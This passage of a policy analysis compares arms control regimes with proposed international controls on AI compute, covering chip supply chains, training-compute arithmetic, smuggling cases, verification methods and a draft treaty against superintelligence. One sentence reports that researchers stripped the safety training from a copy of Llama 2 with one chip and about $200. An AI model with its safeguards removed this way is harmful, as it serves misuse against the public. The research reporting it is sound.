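The chemical weapons treaty has worked well even though it rates poorly on several of the conditions for input controls. Its success therefore probably comes less from control of ingredients than from the ban itself, which covers a weapon the largest armies had little use for by the 1990s. The inspectors contributed more by watching the destruction of old stocks than by finding new ones.

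### Do governments sign only what is easy?

A high rate of compliance may be weak evidence that a treaty works. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She goes to thirty concerts, counts the mistakes, and finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, but those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

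Governments can choose easy treaties in the same way. Downs and his co-authors argued that states comply because most treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. They were answering scholars, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states mostly keep their agreements without any threat of punishment. The Chayeses blamed most violations on vague wording or a lack of means to comply.

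A treaty's "depth of cooperation" is the distance between what it requires and what a state would otherwise have done. In one example, two countries tax each other's goods at 100%. A treaty that cuts these tariffs by 5% holds if a country that cheats faces two rounds of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation because the gains from cheating are larger, and even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. The numbers depend on the example, but deeper agreements need stronger punishments whenever the gains from cheating grow faster than the benefits of the treaty.

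This objection applies to much of the evidence on arms control. The laser protocol banned a weapon that armies had barely begun to buy. The United States destroyed its chemical weapons under the 1993 treaty, but Congress had already ordered most of them destroyed in 1985. Most members of the Mine Ban Treaty had no use for mines, and Finland and Poland left without penalty once they wanted mines again.

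The objection does not apply to some cases, because the state never chose the limits. Iraq wanted nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but the Security Council ordered it to disarm after it lost a war. Sanctions, inspections and air strikes followed, and by 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes. After the First World War, Allied officers supervised Germany's disarmament, and British and French officials agreed at the time that the supervision worked. The Allies withdrew it in the 1920s, and Germany rearmed in the 1930s. In both countries, intrusive inspection restrained an unwilling government, but only while the victorious powers were willing to enforce it.

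South Korea and Taiwan also wanted nuclear weapons and stopped because the United States could withdraw its protection. The countries targeted by missile export controls never agreed to forgo the technology, so India's long wait for a hydrogen-burning rocket engine is evidence that refusing to sell can work without the buyer's consent. But the exporters chose which goods to restrict, and they may have picked those whose sales mattered least to them.

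Two agreements between equals are less likely to have lasted just because they were easy to keep. In the Second World War, Churchill seriously considered using gas, which the Geneva Protocol prohibited, and fear of German retaliation helped to dissuade him. Under the INF Treaty, which lasted until 2019, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, many of them new and expensive. Each side could have responded to cheating by building the missiles again.

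In all these cases someone could punish a violation, as Downs and colleagues would expect. Reciprocity and the response to breaches therefore matter more than the table suggests, because several of its regimes have seldom had to restrain a state that badly wanted the weapon.

Five regimes are too few to prove a rule with eleven conditions, because some combination of conditions would fit almost any outcome. The regimes also aren't independent, because governments modelled the chemical inspectorate on the IAEA. Vaynman and Volpe reduce the small-sample problem by examining 29 episodes, but they graded the technologies themselves, and the ratings of some, such as rockets, change over time.

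A single case can still show that a condition is unnecessary. The laser protocol shows that a ban can last without inspectors if armies hardly want the weapon, and the nuclear arms treaties show that complicated rules can work between two rivals in peacetime. But no case here shows that a ban can hold in a desperate war without reciprocity, because in none of them did an army under attack give up a weapon it believed it needed while the enemy was free to use it.

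## Does AI compute have the properties that made fissile material controllable?

Governments can control plutonium and highly enriched uranium because every nuclear bomb needs one or the other, few plants make them, and inspectors can measure them. Most proposals to limit advanced AI assume that compute has similar properties. The chips mostly do, but they are used to make models, which are files that anyone can copy, and developers need fewer chips each year to make an equally capable model.

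### The case for controlling chips

AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and people who can combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these for governments to control. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s the United States tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object, and while one company uses it, nobody else can use the same capacity.

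Compute is said to have four properties. It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that uses as much electricity as a town. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can refuse to let others use them. It is quantifiable, because an owner can count the chips and look up each one's speed. And its supply chain is concentrated, with only one or two companies able to carry out some steps.

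Compute is easier to control than nuclear technology in some of these respects. Its supply is more concentrated, since each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to a count that Sastry and colleagues cite. Chips are also easier to count. A data centre with 20,000 chips can account for every one, whereas a reprocessing plant can rarely account for exactly all of its material.

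However, compute is harder to detect than fissile material once it leaves a large data centre. Chips emit no radiation that border instruments could detect, and a crate of them looks like any other electronics. The buildings that house large clusters are visible from above, but the chips inside are not. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centres had a capacity of more than 100 MW in 2023, and most large data centres hold ordinary computers.

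### Who makes the chips

Chip factories print circuit patterns on silicon with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is still the only one with EUV machines in series production, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian-language report on Chinese plans to build such machines. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses ASML's machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

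Nvidia, whose chips TSMC makes, had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Google, Amazon and AMD now compete with their own designs, but TSMC makes most of those too. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. A few governments could therefore agree on controls covering almost the whole supply, as long as China could not replace it.

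Chinese factories still rely on an older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. The best DUV machines, known as immersion machines, print through a film of water. They can make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, but errors accumulate and fewer of the chips work. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China had begun producing its own immersion machines by July 2026. The plan is to make five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, according to reporting by The Information relayed in bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. ASML expects to ship about 130 in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% the next year. If both kept to plan, Chinese output would grow from about 4% of ASML's to about 12%. Some critical parts of the Chinese machines still come from Japan.

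Chinese companies already sell other chipmaking tools in quantity, but lithography is their weak point, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. China is further from producing EUV machines than DUV machines. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, relays a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, which produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The official target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In October 2026 another Chinese company, Landau Flint, exhibited an EUV light source and said series production was three to five years away. One of its models produces a little over 15 W, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), while a commercial machine needs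 hundreds of watts.

The Shenzhen team, which employed former ASML engineers and took parts from second-hand machines, resembles A. Q. Khan's operation in some ways. But a basic centrifuge is far simpler than an EUV machine, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The mirrors alone take months to make and align. China has one of the world's largest industrial economies and still lacks a working EUV machine, so few other countries are likely to build one. Chip controls aimed at China may remain mostly effective until about 2030, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1968.

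Denying a country chips also gives it a reason to build its own industry, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. The Chinese electronics company Huawei is trying to do without the best lithography by shortening the paths that signals travel inside a chip and packing the circuits more densely. It claims this will let it match the transistor density of a far more advanced manufacturing process by 2031.

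### How many chips a model needs

The number of chips a training run needs depends on its size, the speed of the chips and the time available:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. A run of that size would need about 37,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip released in 2022, for 90 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each chip averages 35% of its maximum speed, it does about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Sastry and colleagues assumed 30%, which would raise the number of chips to about 43,000. At 1.4 kW each, including a share of the cooling, 37,000 chips draw about 51 MW.

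A large training cluster is expensive and hard to hide. But researchers keep finding better training methods, so training a model with the same abilities takes less compute each year. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will be a ninth of today's level in two years.

| Years later | Compute for the same capability | H100 chips for a 90-day run | Power | Official plutonium quantity for one bomb |
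|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 37,000 | 51 MW | 8 kg |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 12,000 | 17 MW | 8 kg |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4,100 | 6 MW | 8 kg |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,400 | 2 MW | 8 kg |

The cost falls just as fast. At $5.60 per chip-hour, the cloud price that Sastry and colleagues used, the original run costs about $440 million. Three years later, even at the same price per chip-hour, the cost is about $16 million, which many companies could afford.

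Bomb designers have also become more efficient, but far less so. A 27-fold improvement on 8 kg of plutonium would mean a bomb made from about 300 g, and no known weapon comes close to that. The IAEA can therefore keep the same significant quantity for decades, while a fixed limit on training compute would miss more and more of the models it was meant to cover.

The threefold rate is an assumption. At twofold a year, the number of chips after three years would be about 4,600, and at fivefold about 300. One real case is consistent with a rate near the middle of that range. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model 21 months later, and V3 was at least as good as the original GPT-4 on most public tests. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours.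 On the assumptions above, that is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or a little over a sixth of GPT-4's total. A threefold annual improvement would predict about a seventh. DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments, so the whole project used more compute.

Some models never needed much compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP. That is why the executive order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. On the same assumptions, a run of that size would take 37 chips for 90 days. Those chips would fit in five ordinary servers, which no plausible inspection system would find.

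### What a count of chips leaves out

Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than uranium, because it does the processing. A government that counts chips therefore learns what their owner could do with them, but not what the owner has done. When a state diverts plutonium, the plutonium is missing from its accounts, but a company that uses its cluster for a forbidden training run still has every chip afterward and can go back to answering customers' questions with them.

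The short useful life of chips helps export controls in one way. Chips fall behind within a few years, so a country that cannot buy new ones sees its relative position worsen, and an exporter that starts restricting sales late can still have an effect. Plutonium-239, by contrast, takes about 24,000 years to lose half its atoms, so a stock made in the 1950s is still dangerous.

Nearly all use of AI chips is civilian, and no physical property distinguishes the harmful uses. This is the main objection to the nuclear comparison in *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The essay argues that nuclear power stations can run without bomb-grade enrichment or reprocessing, whereas the same AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. It overstates the contrast, since civilian enrichment and reprocessing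 can also bring a state close to a bomb. Still, an inspector can measure the enrichment of a sample and compare it with a limit. The nearest equivalent for AI is the FLOP count, which predicts a model's abilities only roughly and less reliably each year.

The same essay raises the problem of who would have to comply. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, but companies built 51 of the notable AI models of 2023 and governments only two. But the essay estimates that the United States and China hold more than two-thirds of the world's compute, so an agreement between them would cover most of it.

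The most serious difference is that people can copy a finished model. Sastry and colleagues concede that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain plutonium, but someone who downloads the weights avoids the expense of training and may need only a few dozen chips to run a copy of a large model. People can also remove the developer's precautions from a copy. Researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with one chip and about $200.

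One argument for acting during training is that nobody can track every copy of a model afterwards. That is a good reason to protect models before release, but it also makes the control fragile. The loss of 8 kg of plutonium from nuclear safeguards would supply one bomb, while a single leak of a model's weights could supply everyone.

Training is also no longer the only large use of chips, because companies that run models for millions of people use a great deal of compute for inference. Google estimated that inference took about 60% of the energy it spent on machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and the share has probably grown across the industry since then. Developers can also use inference to improve a model's results, for example by having it produce many answers to a question and picking the best. The compute used in training therefore understates what the model can do.

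When running a model takes many chips, chip controls can limit how widely a state or company uses a model it already has, which a limit on training would not do. If one copy needs about 36 chips, then 37,000 chips can run about 1,000 copies at once, and a thief with a stolen model and 360 chips can run ten. Chip controls do little about a user who needs only one copy, or about the small chips inside a weapon.

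### What the American controls have let through

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers past the controls. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in March prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. They allegedly steered $2.5 billion of orders through a company in South-East Asia, with at least $510 million worth of servers going on to China. Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). One of the three men pleaded guilty in November. If each real server held the usual eight chips, the shipment contained about 17,000, nearly half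 the number in the example above. Chinese companies have also rented chips in countries such as Malaysia, as News' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) describes. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required a licence to supply chips to any data centre that sells Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 12 years on that many chips, but after three years of threefold annual progress, reaching the same capability would take less than six months.

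The largest flow of chips to China was legal. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US government approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional data in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Some may not have shipped, but the total is about 50 times the number in the Super Micro case. Chinese developers have also learned to do more with fewer chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek's cheap, capable models as evidence that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, though it accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because American companies can apply the same methods to far more chips. DeepSeek's success shows that a company with limited compute can follow closely behind the leaders, but not that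 it can overtake them.

### Does the danger lie at the frontier or behind it?

Supporters of compute controls reply that although reaching any particular level of capability takes fewer chips and gets cheaper, training the best model of the day gets more expensive, because leading developers use the same improvements and add more compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023. At that pace, the largest runs would grow 64-fold in three years. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, a run of that size would then need about 2.4 million H100s and more than 3 GW. Newer chips would reduce those numbers, but nobody could hide such a cluster, and a developer with 1,400 chips would have less than a thousandth of its compute.

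Spending on the largest training runs cannot keep growing at this pace. On one projection that Sastry and colleagues cite, the largest run would cost about 2.2% of American economic output by 2032, as much as the Apollo programme cost per year. Developers might also spread a run over many smaller sites. In 2022, researchers at the company Together trained a modest model on chips linked by slow internet connections, according to CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023). This would be inefficient for the largest models, but it could make detection harder.

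Whether the reply succeeds depends on what governments fear. If they fear that a rival's army will gain an advantage, relative capability matters most, and a control that keeps the rival a few years behind is enough. The reply also succeeds if the main danger is a new kind of system that its own developers cannot control, since such a system would probably appear first in the largest training runs. Only a few companies would carry out those runs, and a government could watch them all.

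If the fear is that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, absolute capability matters more than relative capability, because the existence of a better model would not make that one safer. Sastry and colleagues answer that the delay gives society time to prepare, and that developers should use the most powerful models to build defences before weaker ones spread. This is plausible for software, where a company could find and repair its own security flaws before attackers had an equally good model. It is less convincing for biology, because a better model can speed up vaccine design, but factories still have to make the vaccine and clinics still have to give it to people.

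The delay is also shorter than the table of chip numbers suggests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Most people who want last year's best capabilities do not have to train a model, because they can wait for someone with a large cluster to give one away.

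That lag depends partly on policy, though. The companies that release leading open-weight models need large clusters too, so a rule on large training runs could cover them and set conditions for release. The rule would have to bind both China and the United States, because DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. If only one of the two governments adopted it, that country's companies would keep their models private and users would download the other country's.

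*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND Corporation study, argues that nuclear-style governance suits AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Frontier models meet the last two conditions today. A model from three years ago may still pose serious risks but no longer take substantial resources to acquire and use. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer uses the governance of genetic engineering as the analogue.

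A compute threshold therefore has to change every year. It must rise if it is meant to cover only the largest runs. If it is meant to keep covering the same dangerous capability, it must fall by about two-thirds a year, and within a few years it would cover ordinary companies and universities. Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least once a year.

### Compute on the six conditions

The table rates compute on the six conditions under which input controls seem to work, beside the earlier ratings for nuclear safeguards.

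| Condition | Nuclear safeguards | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Essential input | High | Medium: essential for training at the frontier, much less so for running a copied model |
| Countable | Medium | High: chips are separate objects with known speeds |
| Few suppliers | Medium | High for now: one maker of EUV machines, but China is working on its own |
| Inspectable civilian use | High | Low: almost all use is civilian, on the same chips |
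| Gains for abstainers | Medium | Low: companies already sell access to good models |
| Response to breaches | Medium | Untested: no agreement exists to breach |

Compute meets the conditions for control better than nuclear material where they concern the chips themselves, and worse where they concern how people use them. Its low rating for inspection is the most open to change, because engineers have proposed ways to check what a data centre is doing without exposing all its work.

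The rating for gains may be too harsh. Paul Scharre suggested to CyberScoop in 2023 that countries joining a control regime could get easier access to powerful models for peaceful work such as scientific research. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, told the same reporter that most states are enthusiastic about the IAEA because of the help they receive. But he saw no clear sign that the market would fail to spread AI's benefits. Rivals might gain more, as Argentina and Brazil did, from the assurance that the other side had stopped too.

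The ratings don't cover whether the strongest states would accept a limit. The political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop that he knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit a technology they considered very important to their security and had no military substitute for. The INF Treaty is consistent with his claim, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept other missiles and bombers that could reach many of the same targets.

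## Could a limit on AI compute be verified, and what rule would it serve?

A count of chips can prove a violation only if a rule forbids something. The IAEA's measurements of plutonium matter because most members of the NPT have promised not to build bombs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) observes that without a clear rule, an inspector cannot tell what counts as cheating.

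### Four rules that a count could serve

- A cap forbids any training run above a set amount of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft that borrows principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- A pause halts large training runs for a time. Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to prepare a "pause button" by tracking chips, licensing buyers and changing the hardware so that it cannot go past a set number of FLOP.
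- A testing rule allows large runs, but developers must measure a model's dangers before they release it widely or train it further. They might test, for example, whether it helps people make weapons of mass destruction.
- Mutual notice allows every run, but each government must declare the large ones in advance and let the other side monitor them.

Mutual notice and a cap need almost the same measurements, because in both cases inspectors must establish that nobody made a large run in secret. But a government can gain more by cheating on a cap. Hiding a run from a rival who is free to train as much as it likes gains surprise, while secretly exceeding a cap may produce a model that nobody else is allowed to match. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the more a government could gain by cheating, the better the chance of catching it must be, so the same inspections might be good enough for mutual notice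 but not for a cap.

A testing rule requires the deepest access, because inspectors must confirm that the model they tested is the one the developer trained and released, and the model is the developer's most valuable secret.

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers an agreement in which the United States and China would notify each other of their training runs. He thinks it could make surprises less damaging without slowing either country. His argument assumes that both governments expect any lead to be temporary. If a lead could become permanent, the country in front would give up an advantage by announcing its runs, and only the country behind would want the deal.

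### What inspectors would have to establish

The most detailed account of how governments might check such rules comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper published by RAND. It covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Developers would declare their chips and what they did with them, and inspectors would then have to confirm four things:

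1. The declared work took place as described.
2. That work obeyed the rule.
3. The declared chips did no other large job.
4. Nobody has a large undeclared group of chips.

A cheat would pick the easiest of these to get round, so the whole system is only about as strong as its weakest check.

To check for hidden jobs on declared chips, inspectors could strike a balance much like the one at a plutonium plant:

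unexplained compute = chip-hours available − chip-hours that the declared work needed

Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours, and inspectors can confirm work that needed 70 million. The missing 2 million may be idle time, repairs, measurement error or a secret run. If each chip averages 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, as in the earlier example of the H100, 2 million chip-hours is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A gap of that size every month would take more than three years to add up to 10^26 FLOP. An error of less than 3% therefore matters little if the limit is 10^26 FLOP, but makes a limit of 10^24 impossible to check this way.

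### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods, which they call layers. Each could in principle confirm all four points, and governments could combine them so that one catches what another misses.

| Layer | What it observes | Readiness | Main cost | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data on each chip | Early versions exist, but attackers can probably defeat them | Perhaps replacing millions of chips | Models and data, if the protection fails |
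| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Needs new devices and unsolved methods of analysis | Redesigned networking hardware, for the strongest version | Samples of models and data |
| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Needs better methods of analysis | Up to one sensor per chip, plus separate computers for analysis | Patterns of use, and parts of models that inspectors re-run |
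| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Could start soon | Low | Trade secrets, if reports stray beyond the rule |
| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning | Could start soon | Low | Trade secrets, if questions stray beyond the rule |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can find | Already in use | Mostly existing budgets | Anything, since the target sets no limits |

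Inspectors could use two security features that some AI chips already have. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software. That software could log each job and sign the log with a secret key, so that the owner could not alter the record of which code and data produced which model without detection. Confidential Computing can let an inspector test a model without seeing it and learn only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

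Attackers have often defeated features of this kind. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security component in 2020 using a laptop. Inspectors from a rival government may also distrust the company that made the chips. A flaw in the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so the only remedy might be new chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

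Devices outside the chips avoid some of this trouble, because both governments can examine a simple sensor more easily than an AI chip, and technicians can add it to equipment already in use. A network tap would record a random sample of the data that servers exchange, since storing everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds at most. Inspectors would look for traffic that the declared work does not explain. Analog sensors measure signals such as power use, which show roughly how much work the chips did but not what the work was, so inspectors would also re-run random stretches of the declared training and check that they got about the same result.

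Inspectors would do this re-running on separate computers, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The host government would guard the building and control what information leaves it, while the inspectors would supply and operate the machines. The host could then be confident that its models had stayed inside, and the inspectors could be confident that nobody had tampered with the test. A developer might still try to fabricate a training history that passes the test, and researchers do not yet know which additional checks would rule this out.

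The other three layers depend on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, so many people could expose a secret project of that size. Governments could reward employees who report violations and arrange regular private meetings between employees and inspectors. A government hiding a project could respond by choosing a small, loyal team, and it will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

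The methods that governments could introduce soon are therefore the ones whose reliability is hardest to judge. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblowers and interviews need relatively little preparation, but they expect that determined governments could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, estimates that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort.

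Little money has gone into this work so far. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one family of devices, and a further $2–10 million expected the following year for work on verification hardware and similar tools. Most of their proposals are designs on paper that no hostile expert has tried to defeat. But governments need not wait for a complete system. In the earlier study of nuclear verification, Baker found that all the strongest inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, and American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

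### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building it. The halt would last until researchers knew how to keep such a system under control, which could take decades.

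The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller ones unrestricted. Companies have already exceeded the upper limit: DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its R1 model. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because, they admit, no one knows how much training is dangerous.

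Governments would gather the world's AI chips into monitored sites. Outside those sites, nobody could hold a group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about three weeks to do 10^22 FLOP and more than five years to do 10^24. A university or small company could therefore keep a useful machine without coming close to a forbidden run.

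The treaty would also ban some research, because better training methods would otherwise force governments to tighten the limits on chips every year, perhaps until the limits covered home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also confirm that the medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

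This combination of a ban with monitored inputs resembles the chemical weapons treaty. Both set thresholds so that small users escape inspection, and both leave most civilian work alone. But the chemical treaty's general-purpose criterion covers even poisons that are on no list, whereas MIRI's draft caps training compute, so a dangerous model that needed less than 10^24 FLOP would not break the cap. The draft's research ban is supposed to fill this gap. It goes much further than the chemical treaty, which lets chemists study almost anything for peaceful purposes. Power would also be shared less widely under MIRI's draft, whose executive council would begin with only the United States and China, while the OPCW's has 41 members.

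Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft would hold back useful AI, end the United States' lead and give governments surveillance powers they might abuse. They think the limits would work if governments adopted them now, but that new methods could weaken them later. They say the political will does not exist, so they suggest that governments begin by building confidence and being open with one another, then add limits as concern grows.

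### Breakout in 33 days

The breakout time for a forbidden training run depends on the number of chips and their speed:

breakout time = FLOP in the forbidden run ÷ (chips × FLOP per second that each achieves)

Suppose a cap forbids runs of 10^26 FLOP, and a country has declared 100,000 chips normally used to answer customers' questions. If its government cheated, the chips could together do 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second and finish a forbidden run in about 33 days.

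| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 days | 9 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 11 months |
| 100,000 | 8 hours | 33 days |
| 1 million | 48 minutes | 3 days |

The shortest times are theoretical, because engineers would struggle to make so many chips work efficiently on one brief job. Newer chips would shorten the others.

Thirty-three days is close to the IAEA's one-month detection goal for the most sensitive nuclear material. Inspectors who visited a data centre once a month might not find the run until it was nine-tenths complete. If they visited weekly, they would find it before it was a quarter done. Governments would also need time to confirm the finding and agree on a response. If that took two weeks, inspectors would have to report the run by day 19.

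A state that wants to turn reactor fuel into a bomb has to move it and process it in special plants, and inspectors may notice. The operator of a data centre can switch to a forbidden training run by loading different software. A cheat could also use a tenth of the chips for eleven months, much as a state might divert a little plutonium at a time. Inspectors would therefore need nearly continuous monitoring and a running total for every site, and visits alone could provide neither. Daley warns that a system that finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model would reveal the violation too late to serve as a warning.

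MIRI's lower cap makes this harder, since 100,000 monitored chips could cross it in a working day. The draft therefore gives inspectors continuous access to the chips, at least until engineers can build reliable monitoring into them. A country that crossed the cap would not necessarily have superintelligence, so governments might still have time to act. But the draft forbids runs smaller than those Baker and colleagues set out to detect, which occupy 2,000 chips for two months and do about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, which might stretch breakout time to ten years or more, but decided against it because people would lose the AI they already use.

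### Secrets in the data centre

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections. Washington asked for seven a year, and Moscow offered only three because it feared spying. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley, who recounts this dispute, concludes that science could not determine either side's number, because each was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept.

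The same cluster may train a commercial model one week and run jobs for an intelligence agency the next. Records of its use could show how quickly a country can gather computing power for an emergency, or which sites serve the military. Managed access would help less here than at a chemical plant, because the data inspectors need are often the data the country wants to keep secret.

Daley describes a cycle that can make the problem worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter checks, and these increase the fear of spying. Better analysis makes inspectors more effective but also lets them infer more from the data they already have. Daley proposes that inspection equipment separate proof of compliance from everything else it records, and that the inspected government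 be able to audit what the inspectors collect and keep. He accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and that nobody has shown such a system working against a hostile state.

Baker, who studied nuclear verification, is more hopeful. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which seems at least as sensitive as the address of a data centre. But an inspector who learned a missile's location still could not use the missile, while one who copied an AI model could run it. Baker recognises this danger and expects states to accept inspections only after researchers have developed secure ways to examine chips. Disclosure is less of a problem for mutual notice and caps than for tests, because inspectors mainly need to know how much computation the chips did. They would still have to re-run parts of some jobs to be sure of the total.

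### Chips that nobody declared

Auditing declared clusters would not reveal an undeclared one, just as the IAEA's accounting in Iraq missed undeclared nuclear work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a guide to ways of verifying AI agreements, recommends tracking chips instead of data centres, since the few companies that make chips are easier to watch. Signal delays between new chips and servers in known places could also show roughly where the chips are. Today's chips are not secure enough for this, and a well-resourced owner could fake the location.

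Chips that have already been sold are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues want police and intelligence agencies to trace them through sales records, electricity use, mandatory reports and challenge inspections. They argue that voluntary registration would fail because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. If about 17,000 chips reached China in the smuggling case involving Super Micro servers, and they were as fast as H100s, they could do 10^24 FLOP in two days and 10^26 in about six and a half months. A cap of 10^26 FLOP could therefore work even if some chips were missing, provided that inspectors found a hoard of that size within a few months.

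### What happens after a violation

Evidence of cheating will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments begin by asking for an explanation, then investigate a particular site, demand closer checks or temporarily shut down the suspect cluster. If the violation is clear, they could impose sanctions, stop selling chips or withdraw from the agreement. Baker and colleagues also mention cyberattacks and military strikes, and MIRI's draft allows coalition members to disrupt a dangerous project if other pressure fails.

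Force might work against a small state with one large data centre, but neither Washington nor Beijing could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. The most believable response to a violation by either of them is for the other to resume training. Both would still have their chips, so each could respond within days, whereas a country that has destroyed its landmines under a treaty is less able to respond in kind. This ability to restart quickly is also the main danger, because a government that suspected the other of cheating might resume training on weak evidence. Inspectors' reports could prevent some of these mistakes, but only if both governments trusted them.

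### What governments agreed in 2026

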